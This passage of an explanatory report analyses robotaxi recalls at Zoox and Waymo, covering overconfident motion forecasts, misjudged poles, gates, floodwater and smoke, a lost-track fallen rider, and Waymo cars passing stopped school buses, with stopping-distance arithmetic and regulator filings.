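Zoox tied the problem to speeds above 40 mph, and stopping distances help explain why. If a car brakes at a constant rate, its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 7 meters per second squared, and also shows how far the car travels if a wrong prediction delays braking by half a second.

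| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in half a second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 9 m | 6 m | 15 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 23 m | 9 m | 32 m |
| 45 mph (20.1 m/s) | 29 m | 10 m | 39 m |

Suppose another car stops across the robotaxi's path 25 meters ahead. At 40 mph, a robotaxi that brakes at once stops with about 2 meters to spare. If its software predicts for half a second that the other car will clear the lane, the robotaxi starts braking with only 16 meters left and hits the car at about 22 mph. At 25 mph, it would still stop about 10 meters short after the same delay.

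The impact speed is so high because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end. With a quarter of the braking distance left, it is still going half as fast as when it began to brake. A car that runs out of room a few meters early can therefore still crash quite hard.

Zoox listed the robotaxi's speed in the Las Vegas crash as 11 mph. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the crash data, defines this figure as the speed at the time of the incident and warns that companies' reports may be incomplete or unverified. If the robotaxi was going 11 mph at contact and braking at 7 meters per second squared, it needed another 1.7 meters to stop. A car going 40 mph covers that distance in a tenth of a second. A slightly earlier correction might have prevented the crash, though the real margin depends on how much the robotaxi had already slowed and turned.

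Stopping distance may be only part of the explanation. The wording of the recall report could also mean that the predictions themselves got worse above 40 mph, for example if the training data contained few cars edging out onto fast roads. Zoox did not say whether its predictions were worse at high speed or equally wrong at lower speeds, where the vehicle had enough room to recover.

### Pausing, slowing down and starting again

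Zoox paused all its driverless cars on the day of the crash. On April 10, it concluded from simulation and other analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It then restarted driverless operation where the maximum speed was below 40 mph but kept the cars off faster routes in Las Vegas.

In effect, Zoox put a temporary speed limit on its routes. This could work even with unrepaired software because, as the arithmetic above shows, a slower car has more time to correct a bad forecast. But Zoox told NHTSA that it confirmed the root cause only on April 11, a day after the restart. Zoox therefore resumed driving before its engineers had fully confirmed why the error occurred, and relied on its simulations having found the right threshold.

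Engineers wrote a software update on April 11 and began testing it in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers on board. The update passed Zoox's internal safety clearance on April 15 and reached the vehicles on April 16 and 17. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Robotaxi crash in Las Vegas led to Zoox recall* (2025) reported that full driverless operation resumed on April 17. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including test vehicles, and software going back to August 2024. Zoox did not say whether it had changed the prediction software, how the planner used its forecasts, or both.

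### When a forecast is too confident

Zoox's phrase "inaccurately confident" describes a forecast that is poorly calibrated. A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen over many cases. When it gives a 90% chance that cars will pull out, about nine in ten of them do. One car that stops does not prove that the system was overconfident, because the forecast allowed for about one in ten to do so. Engineers have to look at many similar situations, on the road or in simulation, to tell whether the system was poorly calibrated or the outcome was just unlikely.

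Overconfidence matters because the planner uses the predicted probabilities to choose an action. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 1 to hard braking, to reflect the risk of a rear-end collision, and 50 to hitting the other car. Steering behind the other car is harmless if that car keeps going but causes a collision if it stops. With a 99% forecast that the car will keep going, steering has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the planner steers. If the true probability is 80%, the expected penalty is 10 and the planner should have braked. The mistake comes from the overconfident forecast, since the planner calculated correctly from the probability it was given.

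Academic work suggests that this weakness is common, although it did not study the models that Cruise, Waymo or Zoox used. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) examines a widely used family of models that predict several possible paths for a road user and assign each a probability. The predicted paths usually include the one the road user actually takes, even when it is unusual, but the probabilities are much less useful. A model may give a low probability to a common and correct path, or very different probabilities to two nearly identical paths. A car's software could therefore include the other driver stopping among its predictions and still plan as if it would not happen.

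The paper connects this to how developers train the models. In "winner-take-all" training, each example mainly corrects the predicted path closest to what the road user actually did. This encourages the model to keep a varied set of paths, which is useful in traffic, but it is less suited to teaching the model how often drivers take each one.

Prediction is particularly difficult in situations like the one in Las Vegas. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a 2025 review, concluded that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new, complex or interactive ones. A car edging out of a driveway is interactive because its driver watches the approaching vehicle and decides whether to go. The review also found that researchers had paid far less attention to calibration than to other ways of handling uncertainty.

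Cruise's and Zoox's software both predicted that a vehicle would keep moving when it was about to stop or already slowing. *SAIL* (2026), which presents another prediction model for rare situations, includes two similar failures. In one, the model predicted that a vehicle would keep moving, but it halted at a stop line. In the other, the model did not anticipate that a vehicle would stop behind another at an intersection. Each vehicle's past motion contained too little evidence that it would stop. On Haight Street, by contrast, the slowing rear half of the bus provided that evidence, but Cruise's software gave it too little weight.

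Developers cannot solve the problem just by making every forecast less certain, because the car would then brake needlessly. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) tested this trade-off with a robot moving among pedestrians. With overconfident predictions, the robot routinely broke its safety limits even though its plans met them mathematically. In one scenario, log loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, was above 1.04 with overconfident predictions and 0.13 with underconfident ones.

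Underconfident predictions could make the robot extremely cautious, which engineers call the "freezing robot" problem. But when the researchers exaggerated the uncertainty about both the pedestrians' future paths and the robot's own position, this spread the probability of a collision so thinly over the map that the robot's safety limits stopped working.

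## Why did robotaxis misjudge poles, gates, floodwater, smoke and a fallen person?

The software wrongly predicted where the bus, the pickup and the turning car would go. In five other recalls, it misjudged something already in front of the robotaxi or beside it: a utility pole, a gate or chain, a flooded lane, a cloud of smoke, and a person lying on the ground.

Such errors can have different causes. Suppose a sheet of plywood is lying in the road. The software may fail to distinguish it from the road surface and never detect an object. It may detect the plywood but misclassify it as cardboard, so the car drives over it. Or it may classify the plywood correctly from 30 meters away but stop tracking it once the hood hides it from the sensors. The car hits the plywood in all three cases, but engineers would have to fix a different part of the software in each.

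The companies' recall reports are rarely precise enough to settle which of these happened. The table goes only as far as their wording allows.

| Recall | Company's wording | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, pole | "assigned a low damage score" | Detected the pole but misjudged its importance |
| Waymo, gates and chains | "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" | Either detection or response, perhaps both |
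| Waymo, flood | "may slow but not stop" | Detected the water but responded too weakly |
| Zoox, smoke | "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" | Probably did not detect the smoke |
| Zoox, fallen rider | "without continuing to detect" | Lost track of the person |

### The pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car but hurt nobody. Waymo told NHTSA that a crash of this kind could happen only if four things were true at once:

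- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and Waymo's map showed no "hard road edge" between the pole and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over nearby.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm the car would do or suffer by hitting the object. A robotaxi needs something like this because it constantly encounters things it can safely touch, such as dead leaves, plastic bags and overhanging twigs, and it cannot brake hard for all of them.

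A planner can treat the score as a penalty and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose that giving up a good place to pull over adds 1 point, brushing against a twig adds 0.1, and hitting a utility pole adds 100. With the correct score, the planner gives up the place. If perception gives the pole the same score as a twig, hitting it adds only 0.1, so the planner drives into the pole. As with an overconfident forecast, the planner calculates correctly from a wrong number.

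The map should have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the score. A hard road edge is presumably a boundary, such as a curb, that the car must not cross. On most streets, utility poles stand behind the curb, so a car that stays inside the edge will never reach them, but in an alley a pole may stand directly on the pavement where vehicles drive. Waymo's repair included updates so that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that in some places it had not met them.

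The map may also explain why the problem stayed hidden for so long. The recalled software and maps went back to March 2022, more than two years before the crash. If the map kept Waymo's cars away from nearly every pole, a wrong damage score would almost never have mattered on the road. A trash can or parked car beside a pole would also have hidden the error, because the robotaxi would have steered around it and happened to miss the pole. Good driving results were therefore weak evidence that the software scored poles correctly.

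Waymo's new software improved the car's response to poles and similar permanent objects, and its new map added hard edges in front of them. Either change alone might have prevented the Phoenix crash, but the map cannot protect the car from a pole that went up after the last map update, and the software will still misjudge some objects. With both in place, the car is at risk only where both fail at the same pole.

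Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the crash, started installing new software eight days later, and had both in every affected car by June 6.

### Gates and chains

NHTSA had already opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo, on May 13, 2024, when the car hit the pole. NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* describes crashes in which the Waymo was the only vehicle being driven. The initial 22 reports included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Ten days after opening the evaluation, NHTSA added the pole crash to the list in its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) and wrote that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

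The sixteen collisions that led to the gates and chains recall took place between December 2022 and December 11, 2024, and none caused an injury. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed them to how its software detected the barrier or how the car responded. That wording does not make clear whether all the collisions had the same cause.

Both explanations are plausible. A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it is thin. Suppose a lidar scans in horizontal lines 0.1 degrees apart. At 50 meters the lines are almost 9 centimeters apart, so a taut chain 2 centimeters thick can hang between two of them and reflect nothing. At 10 meters the lines are less than 2 centimeters apart, and at least one must hit the chain. But a car at 25 mph needs about 9 meters to stop, even braking hard, so detecting the chain at 10 meters leaves almost no margin. Real chains sag across several scan lines,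 and cameras may detect them sooner, but a chain still gives the software much less data than a wall does.

A gate is usually large enough to detect, but the car also has to determine how to respond to it. A closed gate may open in a few seconds, stay shut all night, or mark a property the car has no permission to enter. Developers could make the car treat every closed gate as a wall, but then it would never enter a parking garage whose gate opens for each arriving vehicle.

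In its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA counted gates and chains as traffic control devices when property owners use them to direct traffic. It asked how Waymo detects and classifies gated properties, how Waymo makes sure its cars are allowed there, and what happens when someone moves a traffic control device after Waymo has mapped it. It also asked what failure mechanism was behind each type of behavior, and whether each car had been within its operating limits or running in a degraded state. The answers would show whether Waymo's problem was mainly one of detection or response. Waymo's public recall report contains only the sentence with the "or", which leaves that question open.

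This repair took much longer than the one for the pole. Waymo wrote that it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before the investigation began and was already working on updates. It released the software that completed the repair on November 7, 2024, almost two years after the earliest collision on NHTSA's list, and finished updating the fleet on December 26. The December 11 collision therefore happened during the rollout, and Waymo did not say which version that car was running.

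Waymo claimed only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, and at least one more followed. In July 2025, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot entrance, then moved forward and hit it at about 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's own account. The car had evidently detected the arm, since it stopped. It may have predicted that the arm would rise, or lost track of it at close range.

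NHTSA closed its investigation that same month, citing the pole and gate recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). CarComplaints's *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* reported that the number of reports had by then grown from 22 to 367, including 109 crashes and one injury. Much of that growth was probably because NHTSA searched more broadly. It had learned of the original 22 cases from crash reports and online videos, but in its second request it told Waymo to list every similar incident since July 2021.

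### The car that slowed down for a flood

On the night of April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

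The floodwater case is the clearest of the five, because Waymo explicitly said that the car had detected the hazard. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle. A flood differs from a puddle in depth, but the surface of muddy water looks much the same at 5 centimeters as at 50.

A few centimeters of water can greatly reduce a car's grip on the road. Suppose a car weighs 2,200 kilograms and has a floor area of 8.5 square meters. For every 10 centimeters the water rises above the floor, the car displaces 850 kilograms of water, which takes that much weight off the tires. At 10 centimeters, the tires carry about 60% of their normal load and have correspondingly less grip. At 26 centimeters the car floats, at least until water leaks in. A current can push it off the road well before the water gets that deep.

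Waymo said the defect was limited to "higher speed roadways" but didn't explain why. Its planner may have been less likely to stop on fast roads, where a stationary car is in greater danger from the traffic behind. Waymo also didn't say whether the software had underestimated the water or had assessed it correctly but given stopping too little priority.

High water had caught another Waymo elsewhere in San Antonio about two weeks before the April 20 event, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Waymo's chronology for NHTSA starts with the April 20 event, perhaps because the earlier one happened on a slower road.

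Waymo responded on April 20 by tightening its operating limits, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It also suspended service in San Antonio and reviewed its flood monitoring there before preparing to reopen, according to Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*.

These limits did not change how the car behaved at a flood, and they depended on Waymo knowing in advance where the water would be. A month later, on May 20, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded street and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had started before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert. The company said such alerts are one of several inputs to its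 weather monitoring. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

A passenger in Atlanta that day described two more encounters with water. Her car tried to pull over for safety but got stuck in a flooded church parking lot, and a Waymo employee had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is accurate, this error differs from the one in the recall, because the San Antonio car slowed down. The Atlanta car may not have detected the water before entering it. Her account also suggests that pulling over can fail as a fallback, because the car left the road for a place that was no safer.

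Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and the storm had delayed "a handful" of others, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported when service resumed. On May 21, the company halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. With San Antonio still closed, service was suspended in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A few days later, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the number at six.

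The Atlanta incident showed that Waymo's operating limits could miss a sudden storm. Waymo had put interim measures in place a month earlier, consisting of those limits and map changes. It had not yet announced any new flood-handling software, so the incident did not test any. Some coverage still treated Atlanta as proof that a software repair had failed. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* referred to a "software patch" that Waymo had sent out less than two weeks before the incident.

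In its letter of May 11, 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo does not appear to have made an amended report public by early December 2026.

Waymo's cars have continued to struggle with water, though not always in the same way. During a storm in San Francisco on November 18, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street and flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger elsewhere in the city said that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

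These cars erred toward caution. Waymo may have changed its software since April, or the cars may have behaved differently because they were on slower city streets, which the recall did not cover. Either way, stopping for all standing water creates its own problems during a storm, when many cars may meet water at once and emergency vehicles need the roads.

Waymo suspended service in the Bay Area that day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later it paused service in San Francisco again, this time before the rain and unusually high tides arrived, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). Pausing in advance works when a storm is forecast, but it stops service across the whole city.

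### Smoke without cones

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed out, and firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes, according to Zoox's report to NHTSA.

Zoox wrote that its software may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke. That wording best fits a detection failure, but the car's hard braking shows that it eventually reacted to something. Zoox did not say whether it reacted to the smoke itself or to a fire truck or firefighter that came into view behind the smoke.

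Smoke is hard for perception software to represent because it has no fixed surface or shape. Lidar pulses scatter off it and produce a loose cloud of points that changes from one cycle to the next. Exhaust fumes and manhole steam have the same effect, and developers usually try to filter them out so that the car does not brake for harmless vapor. A filter that is too aggressive could also remove smoke from a fire. Zoox has not reported that this happened, but it described the repair as an enhancement of an "existing capability", so the software already had some way of handling smoke.

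Smoke is dangerous mainly because of what it hides. An empty list of objects normally means that the road is clear, but in smoke it may mean only that the sensors cannot see. If the car treats the hidden road as empty, nothing prompts it to slow down. A car that recognizes that its view is blocked can slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 15 meters ahead, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, its maximum safe speed is about 28 mph.

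Zoox noted that no cones marked off the scene when its robotaxi arrived. Cones might have helped, although Waymo reported that same month that its cars had entered freeway construction zones. Firefighters arriving at a burning building have more urgent work than setting out cones, so a robotaxi has to recognize some emergency scenes from smoke, flashing lights and people in the road.

In early July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to self-driving companies about a "clear pattern" of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. The letter described cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and cones (Shepardson, 2026, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*). Zoox's single smoke event looks less isolated in light of the letter, although it covered several companies and many kinds of error.

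As an interim remedy, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. These measures, like Waymo's flood limits, help only once the company knows where the hazard is. The new software followed less than four weeks after the event.

### The rider beside the wheels

On May 8, 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

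Zoox told NHTSA that its software could lose track of a person lying in certain places right beside the vehicle. This could happen when the vehicle was stationary, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 meters per second (about 1 mph). The vehicle might then drive off "without continuing to detect" the person.

A self-driving car tracks an object by matching what its sensors detect in each cycle with what they detected in the last. If the sensors lose an object, the software has to determine how long to keep accounting for it. Cruise's software had relied too heavily on earlier detections of the front half of a bus that was no longer in view. Zoox's software could make the opposite error and stop accounting for a person who was still there.

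Zoox did not explain why this happened. Sensors near the roof may have a poor view of the ground right beside the vehicle. Software also commonly discards sensor readings from the car's own body, and it could discard readings from a person pressed against the car as well. Neither problem matters much for a standing pedestrian, because the sensors can still detect the upper body.

The danger was well known by then, because in October 2023 a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath it. Zoox's vehicles have a separate impact detector that alerts remote staff, which might help in such a situation. Zoox said the risk did not arise at higher speeds because of this detector and because its software was very unlikely to lose track of a person while the vehicle was moving.

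But the San Francisco event also began with an impact, and the robotaxi still set off. Zoox did not say in its report whether the detector registered the scooter. The impact may have been hard to detect. A rider and scooter weighing 90 kilograms together that hit a 2,500-kilogram vehicle at 4 meters per second without bouncing off would change its speed by only about 0.14 meters per second, and by less if its brakes were on. A detector sensitive enough to register every such impact might also react to potholes and slamming doors.

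The detector may also have worked, but too slowly for anyone to stop the car in time. As Zoox described it, the system notifies people but does not itself hold the vehicle still. A car accelerating gently from a stop, at 1 meter per second squared, moves half a meter in one second and 2 meters in two. A remote employee would have to receive the alert, look at the right camera and stop the car before it covered that distance. A rule that automatically kept the car stationary after any impact until someone had checked around it would not depend on how quickly that person reacted.

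Zoox took all its driverless vehicles off the road that day and kept them off until it had installed new software on May 21. A month earlier, after the Las Vegas crash, it had resumed driving within two days by avoiding fast roads. This time it could not limit the risk in a similar way, because a robotaxi has to stop and set off again on every trip.

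## Why did Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, before and after the fix?

In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Some cars slowed or stopped for the bus but set off again too early. Waymo finished installing new software on all 3,067 affected cars on November 17 and filed recall 25E-084 in December. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. In January 2026, one did so after a remote employee gave it a wrong answer about the bus.

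### Two features that worked against each other

When a school bus stops for children, its driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, approaching drivers must then stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars had software for yielding to school buses. They also had an older feature that made a car move on if it was holding up a "priority vehicle", a category that included public buses and school buses.

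That feature makes sense on its own. A city bus may be trying to leave a stop while a robotaxi waits in the space the bus needs. If each waits for the other, the robotaxi can end the deadlock by driving on.

The problem began with the August 2025 software release, which changed the prediction method. Waymo told NHTSA that after the change, the software sometimes determined that a car yielding to a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. If the software determined that the car was blocking the school bus, it was wrong about why the bus had stopped. The bus was waiting for children and would have stayed there even if the road had been empty.

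Suppose the older feature makes the car move whenever the software estimates a more than 50% chance that the car is blocking a bus that is trying to set off. For a school bus with flashing lights, the old prediction method estimates 5%, so the car waits, but the new method estimates 60%, so the car drives past. The older feature hasn't changed, and an engineer who tested it alone would find that it worked as designed.

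Testing the new prediction software alone could miss the problem too. If one forecast in a thousand concerns a stopped school bus, getting all of those wrong lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so a new method that improved the other forecasts by a full point would still look like clear progress. To find the error, developers would have to test the complete driving software at a school bus stop, and run the test long enough for the car to set off again.

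Waymo's fix made the software prioritize staying stopped for flashing lights or an extended stop arm over getting out of another vehicle's way. The car should wait even if it wrongly predicts that the bus is about to move. But this works only if the software recognizes that the vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are on.

### Why detecting children is not enough

Waymo told NHTSA that none of these events caused a collision and that the sensors and software for detecting people and avoiding crashes worked normally as its cars passed the buses. A robotaxi that passed a bus illegally would therefore still have braked for a child it detected.

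A bus hides children until they step out from behind it. Suppose a robotaxi passes at 20 mph and a child appears 6 meters ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 meters per second squared, the car needs about 8.4 meters to stop, so it hits the child at about 13 mph. At 5 mph, it would stop in about 1 meter.

The law avoids this problem by making drivers wait whether or not they can see a child. NHTSA attributed 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*. Almost half of those killed were pedestrians under 18.

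### The bus in Atlanta

The incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation happened in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side. It passed both the stop arm and the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking too close to the bus.

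NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's explanation for the Atlanta incident differs from the mechanism in the recall. The company said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

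Hidden signals could plausibly explain why the car set off after first stopping. The stop arm is on a bus's left side, and the red lights face forward and backward, so both are hard to see from the right. But the car then drove across the front of the bus, where the lights should have come into view, and continued past the stop arm, so hidden signals do not explain the whole maneuver.

Waymo's recall report also dates the first known case of the recalled behavior to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. It was probably not the Atlanta encounter, since the Atlanta car stopped and that encounter became known through a video, but Waymo did not name the city where the September 22 case happened.

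### How Waymo found the pattern

The August release didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so the first known event came about a week later. In October, Waymo noticed that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and its engineers traced the increase to the conflict between the two features. A quick software fix, or hotfix, reached the last car on November 17, eight weeks after the first known event.

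Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the recalled behavior, all for events between September 25 and November 14. The September 22 event led to no citation, so citations undercount the problem. But the first cited event came only three days later, and by then Waymo's monitoring had recorded an example of the behavior. Waymo did not say when its staff first reviewed that recording.

### What Austin's cameras recorded

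The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) can count such incidents because in 2024 it put cameras on all 519 of its buses to record drivers who pass illegally. It posted videos of 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

That is at least seven more than the 12 citations Waymo linked to the recalled behavior, although both counts end on the same day. Some citations may not have reached Waymo before it filed the recall, or some violations may have had a different cause. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and some did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The recall covers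 cars that were stopped or stopping and then drove on, so a car that never slowed for the bus does not fit it. The hotfix also changed other behavior around school buses, which suggests Waymo knew of more than one weakness.

On November 5, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that it had updated its software to improve its cars' performance around school buses. The district replied on November 20 that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. In one of them, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district concluded in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

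Those five violations are weaker evidence against the hotfix than they appear. Waymo began installing it on November 5, and all five happened by November 14, before the rollout ended. The district could not tell from a video which software a car was running. The violations did show that Waymo had reassured the district too early in its letter.

Later violations are better evidence. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations, so at least five had happened after November 14. The table divides the count into periods. The number of school weeks in each period is an estimate that allows for holidays.

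| Period | Stage of the hotfix | Violations | School weeks | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 4 | Not yet installed | 14 | 11 | 1.3 |
| November 5 to 14 | Rollout under way | 5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| November 15 to mid-January | Complete from November 17 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

The weekly rate of violations fell from 1.5 across the first two periods to about 1.0 afterwards. If nothing had changed, about one in four such five-week periods would still have had five or fewer violations. The hotfix did not end the problem in Austin, and the count there is too small to show whether it reduced it.

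The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. Waymo refused this request, which would have been a tighter operating limit like the ones it later used for floods and freeways. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving during those hours, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on December 5.

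In early December, Waymo also accepted the district's offer to test its cars with real buses. It brought two cars to the district's parking lot and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers, which Hafezizadeh had provided. According to Hafezizadeh, Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after that.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later said that the company was working with the district to collect data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions", which suggests that Waymo was also trying to improve how its cars recognize the signals. Flashing lights are harder to recognize than a steady red light. If a lamp is on half the time, about half of a camera's short exposures will show it dark, so the software has to combine several images to detect the flashing. Differences in lamps and flash rates between buses make this harder.

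### The wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation happened on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, is examining it along with similar incidents in Austin. The agency published its first account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

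At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, so oncoming traffic had to stop too. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

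The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, another human driver passed it in the right eastbound lane. An employee in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind the Waymo followed without a crash.

The employee's answer was wrong because the vehicle was a school bus with its signals on. NTSB has not said why the employee gave that answer. The lights may have been hard to see in the video, or the employee may have inferred from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading. The question also combined two questions, so a "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

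The order of events strongly suggests that the car moved because of the answer to its request for help, although NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. This failure differs from the one in the recall. The car had stopped correctly and requested help, and nothing in NTSB's account indicates that its software had classified it as blocking the bus. The hotfix gave staying stopped priority over making way for other vehicles, but this could not help once the software was operating as if there were no school bus with active signals.

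NHTSA had already asked about this possibility. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 3, 2025), it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria the car or the remote staff use to decide that the car may proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance involved in an incident.

The NTSB is also investigating a January 14 incident involving a second bus, on a route for students with special needs. In the spring, it added a March 25 incident in which a Waymo passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The NTSB has not published a comparable account of remote assistance in either case, so it is unclear whether a wrong answer from remote assistance was a rare lapse or a regular cause of the later violations.

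### NHTSA's recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. In a recall query, the agency investigates whether an earlier recall solved the problem. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

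The majority of incidents could have come after the fix even if they became less frequent, because the period after the fix was longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and about 35 school weeks followed before NHTSA opened the query. If NHTSA had found 10 incidents in the first period and 11 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 70%. Growth in driving would also add incidents.

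Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported that NHTSA's filing marks both the total number of incidents and the number that came from Waymo as confidential. The filing separately lists eight citations from the Austin district, far fewer than the district's own count, without explaining the difference. Many incidents followed the repair, but the public cannot calculate whether they became rarer.

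Judging the hotfix requires knowing why cars that had it still passed stopped school buses, as well as how often they did. If the software still drove on because it calculated that the car was blocking the bus, the repair failed at its main task. The repair may have worked but covered only part of the problem if the cars missed the bus's signals or received a wrong answer from remote staff. Waymo's freeway recalls raise a similar question, since the company filed a second one within months of the first.

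NHTSA has asked for material that could distinguish these cases. In December, it requested video of each incident, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions of how other road users would move. Investigators could use these to check whether the car had predicted that the bus was about to set off.

In response to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*, specifies that Waymo meant citations involving school buses. If the claim is correct, it is an improvement over fall 2025, when Austin alone recorded more than one violation a week.

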